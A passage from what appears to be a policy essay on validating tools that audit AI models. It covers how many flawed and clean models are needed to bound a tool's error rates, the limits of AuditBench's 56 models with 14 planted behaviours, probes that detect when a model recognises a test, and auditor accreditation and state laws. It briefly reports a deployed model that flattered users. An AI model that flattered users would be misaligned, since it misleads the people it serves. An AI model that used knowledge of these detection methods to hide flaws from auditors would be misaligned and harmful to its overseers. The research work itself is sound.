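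The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a tool raises no alarm on 59 clean models, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 clean models. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, of which 100 concern real problems, a tool that missed 5% of the problems and raised false alarms on 5% of the other checks would give 95 true reports and 45 false ones. About 32% of its reports would be wrong, slightly above the level at which Coverity's troubles began, but the chance of a real problem after a clean result would fall from 5.8% with the original tool to 0.6%. An auditor using the tool only to find leads could accept much higher error rates.

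The clean models have to resemble the flawed ones in every way except the flaw. If the testers trained the flawed models on thousands of extra conversations and left the clean ones untouched, a tool could pass just by detecting the extra training. The testers should therefore train the clean models on a similar amount of harmless material.

The cases can be transcripts if an auditor only needs to show that a probe detects when one particular model recognises a test. That would take 59 transcripts in which the model is known to have recognised a test and 59 in which it is known not to have. They should come from different tests, because 59 variations on one scenario would hardly be independent. The result would apply only to that model.

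### Why AuditBench's 56 models are not enough

AuditBench would come close to this standard if its 56 models were independent. A tool that identified the flaw in all of them would then have shown a detection rate of at least 94.8%. The models are related, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues made them by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. A tool that recognises flattery in one version is more likely to recognise it in the other three. If a tool always caught either all four versions of a behaviour or none, there would be only 14 independent cases, and a perfect score would show a detection rate of at least 81%. The researchers also used six of the behaviours to tune their tools. Under the same assumption, a perfect score on the other eight would show a rate of at least 69%.

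The real figures would lie between these extremes, because the method of planting a behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to find. But all 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so even a perfect score would give little assurance about a model with a different architecture. The smaller Qwen versions provide a second base model but have the same 14 behaviours. The 896 runs per tool measure how consistently the agent finds those behaviours, not whether it would find others.

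A better set would have at least 59 different behaviours, planted by several teams in several base models. It would be expensive, but AuditBench shows that researchers can automate much of the work.

Even 59 successes would support a conclusion only about flaws like those in the trial, and natural flaws may be spread more widely through a model. No calculation can correct for this difference, because nobody has a list of natural flaws to sample from at random.

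Developers could help by lending testers model versions with known natural flaws, such as the ChatGPT update that flattered users or the early Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. If a tool found all 59 planted flaws but only five of ten natural ones, an auditor should judge it by the second result. Even finding all ten would show only that the detection rate is at least 74%, and the sample would still exclude flaws nobody has noticed.

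### Accreditation and evaluator standards

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is the existing system that best fits such a trial. This is the international standard for laboratories that carry out tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent and impartial and has shown that its methods suit their purpose. The laboratory has to know how uncertain its measurements are, keep records that would let someone repeat a test, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers specific tests, so an AI auditor could in principle apply for just one, such as detecting test awareness with a certain version of a probe.

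However, the standard does not provide the samples. A water laboratory can buy water with a known amount of lead to check its instrument's accuracy. An AI auditor would need models with known flaws, and the 59 flawed and 59 clean models would serve that purpose.

Other forms of accreditation concern companies more than instruments. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that the firm Aprio may now certify how organisations govern their AI. A company could hold such a certificate without anyone having examined its model's activations. The American accountants' association (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company go further with a joint offering that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Assessors repeat the tests every quarter. Bramwell (2026),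 in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

The rules for auditors are still vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a September 2026 accord between the White House and large AI companies calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who may conduct them or what independence requires. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Her proposals cover assessors' qualifications, methods and conflicts of interest, but don't mention the error rates of the assessors' tools.

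Technical guidance is more useful but doesn't yet cover interpretability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The paper tells third-party evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. An auditor could apply both rules to a deception probe. But the guidance mainly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which is the purpose of most tools discussed here, and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

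NIST's planned testing standard won't prescribe methods because they are changing too fast. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers how developers should report tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A similar standard for interpretability findings could require an auditor to state the tool's version and error rates, but someone would still have to measure those rates.

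State laws will soon increase the demand for auditors. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a companion to California's SB 813 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits.

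SB 813 comes closest to regulating tools. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire these organizations. Applicants for designation must describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, and their pay can't depend on the results of an assessment. An earlier version would also have had the state develop minimum safety standards, but legislators removed this in August 2026, which the software trade group BSA welcomed. The agency will therefore know which tools an auditor uses but may have no standard to judge them by.

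It could fill that gap by asking applicants for the results of an acceptance test. A neutral body would have to build the test models, keep them secret so that vendors can't tune their tools to them, and replace them after use. NIST's static analysis exposition shows that a public agency can run such trials, at least for software. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme that would accredit auditors at several levels, with endorsements for specialties. An endorsement for interpretability could require the auditor's own team to pass the test with the tool it intends to use, since AuditBench's agents often had the evidence and still missed the flaw.
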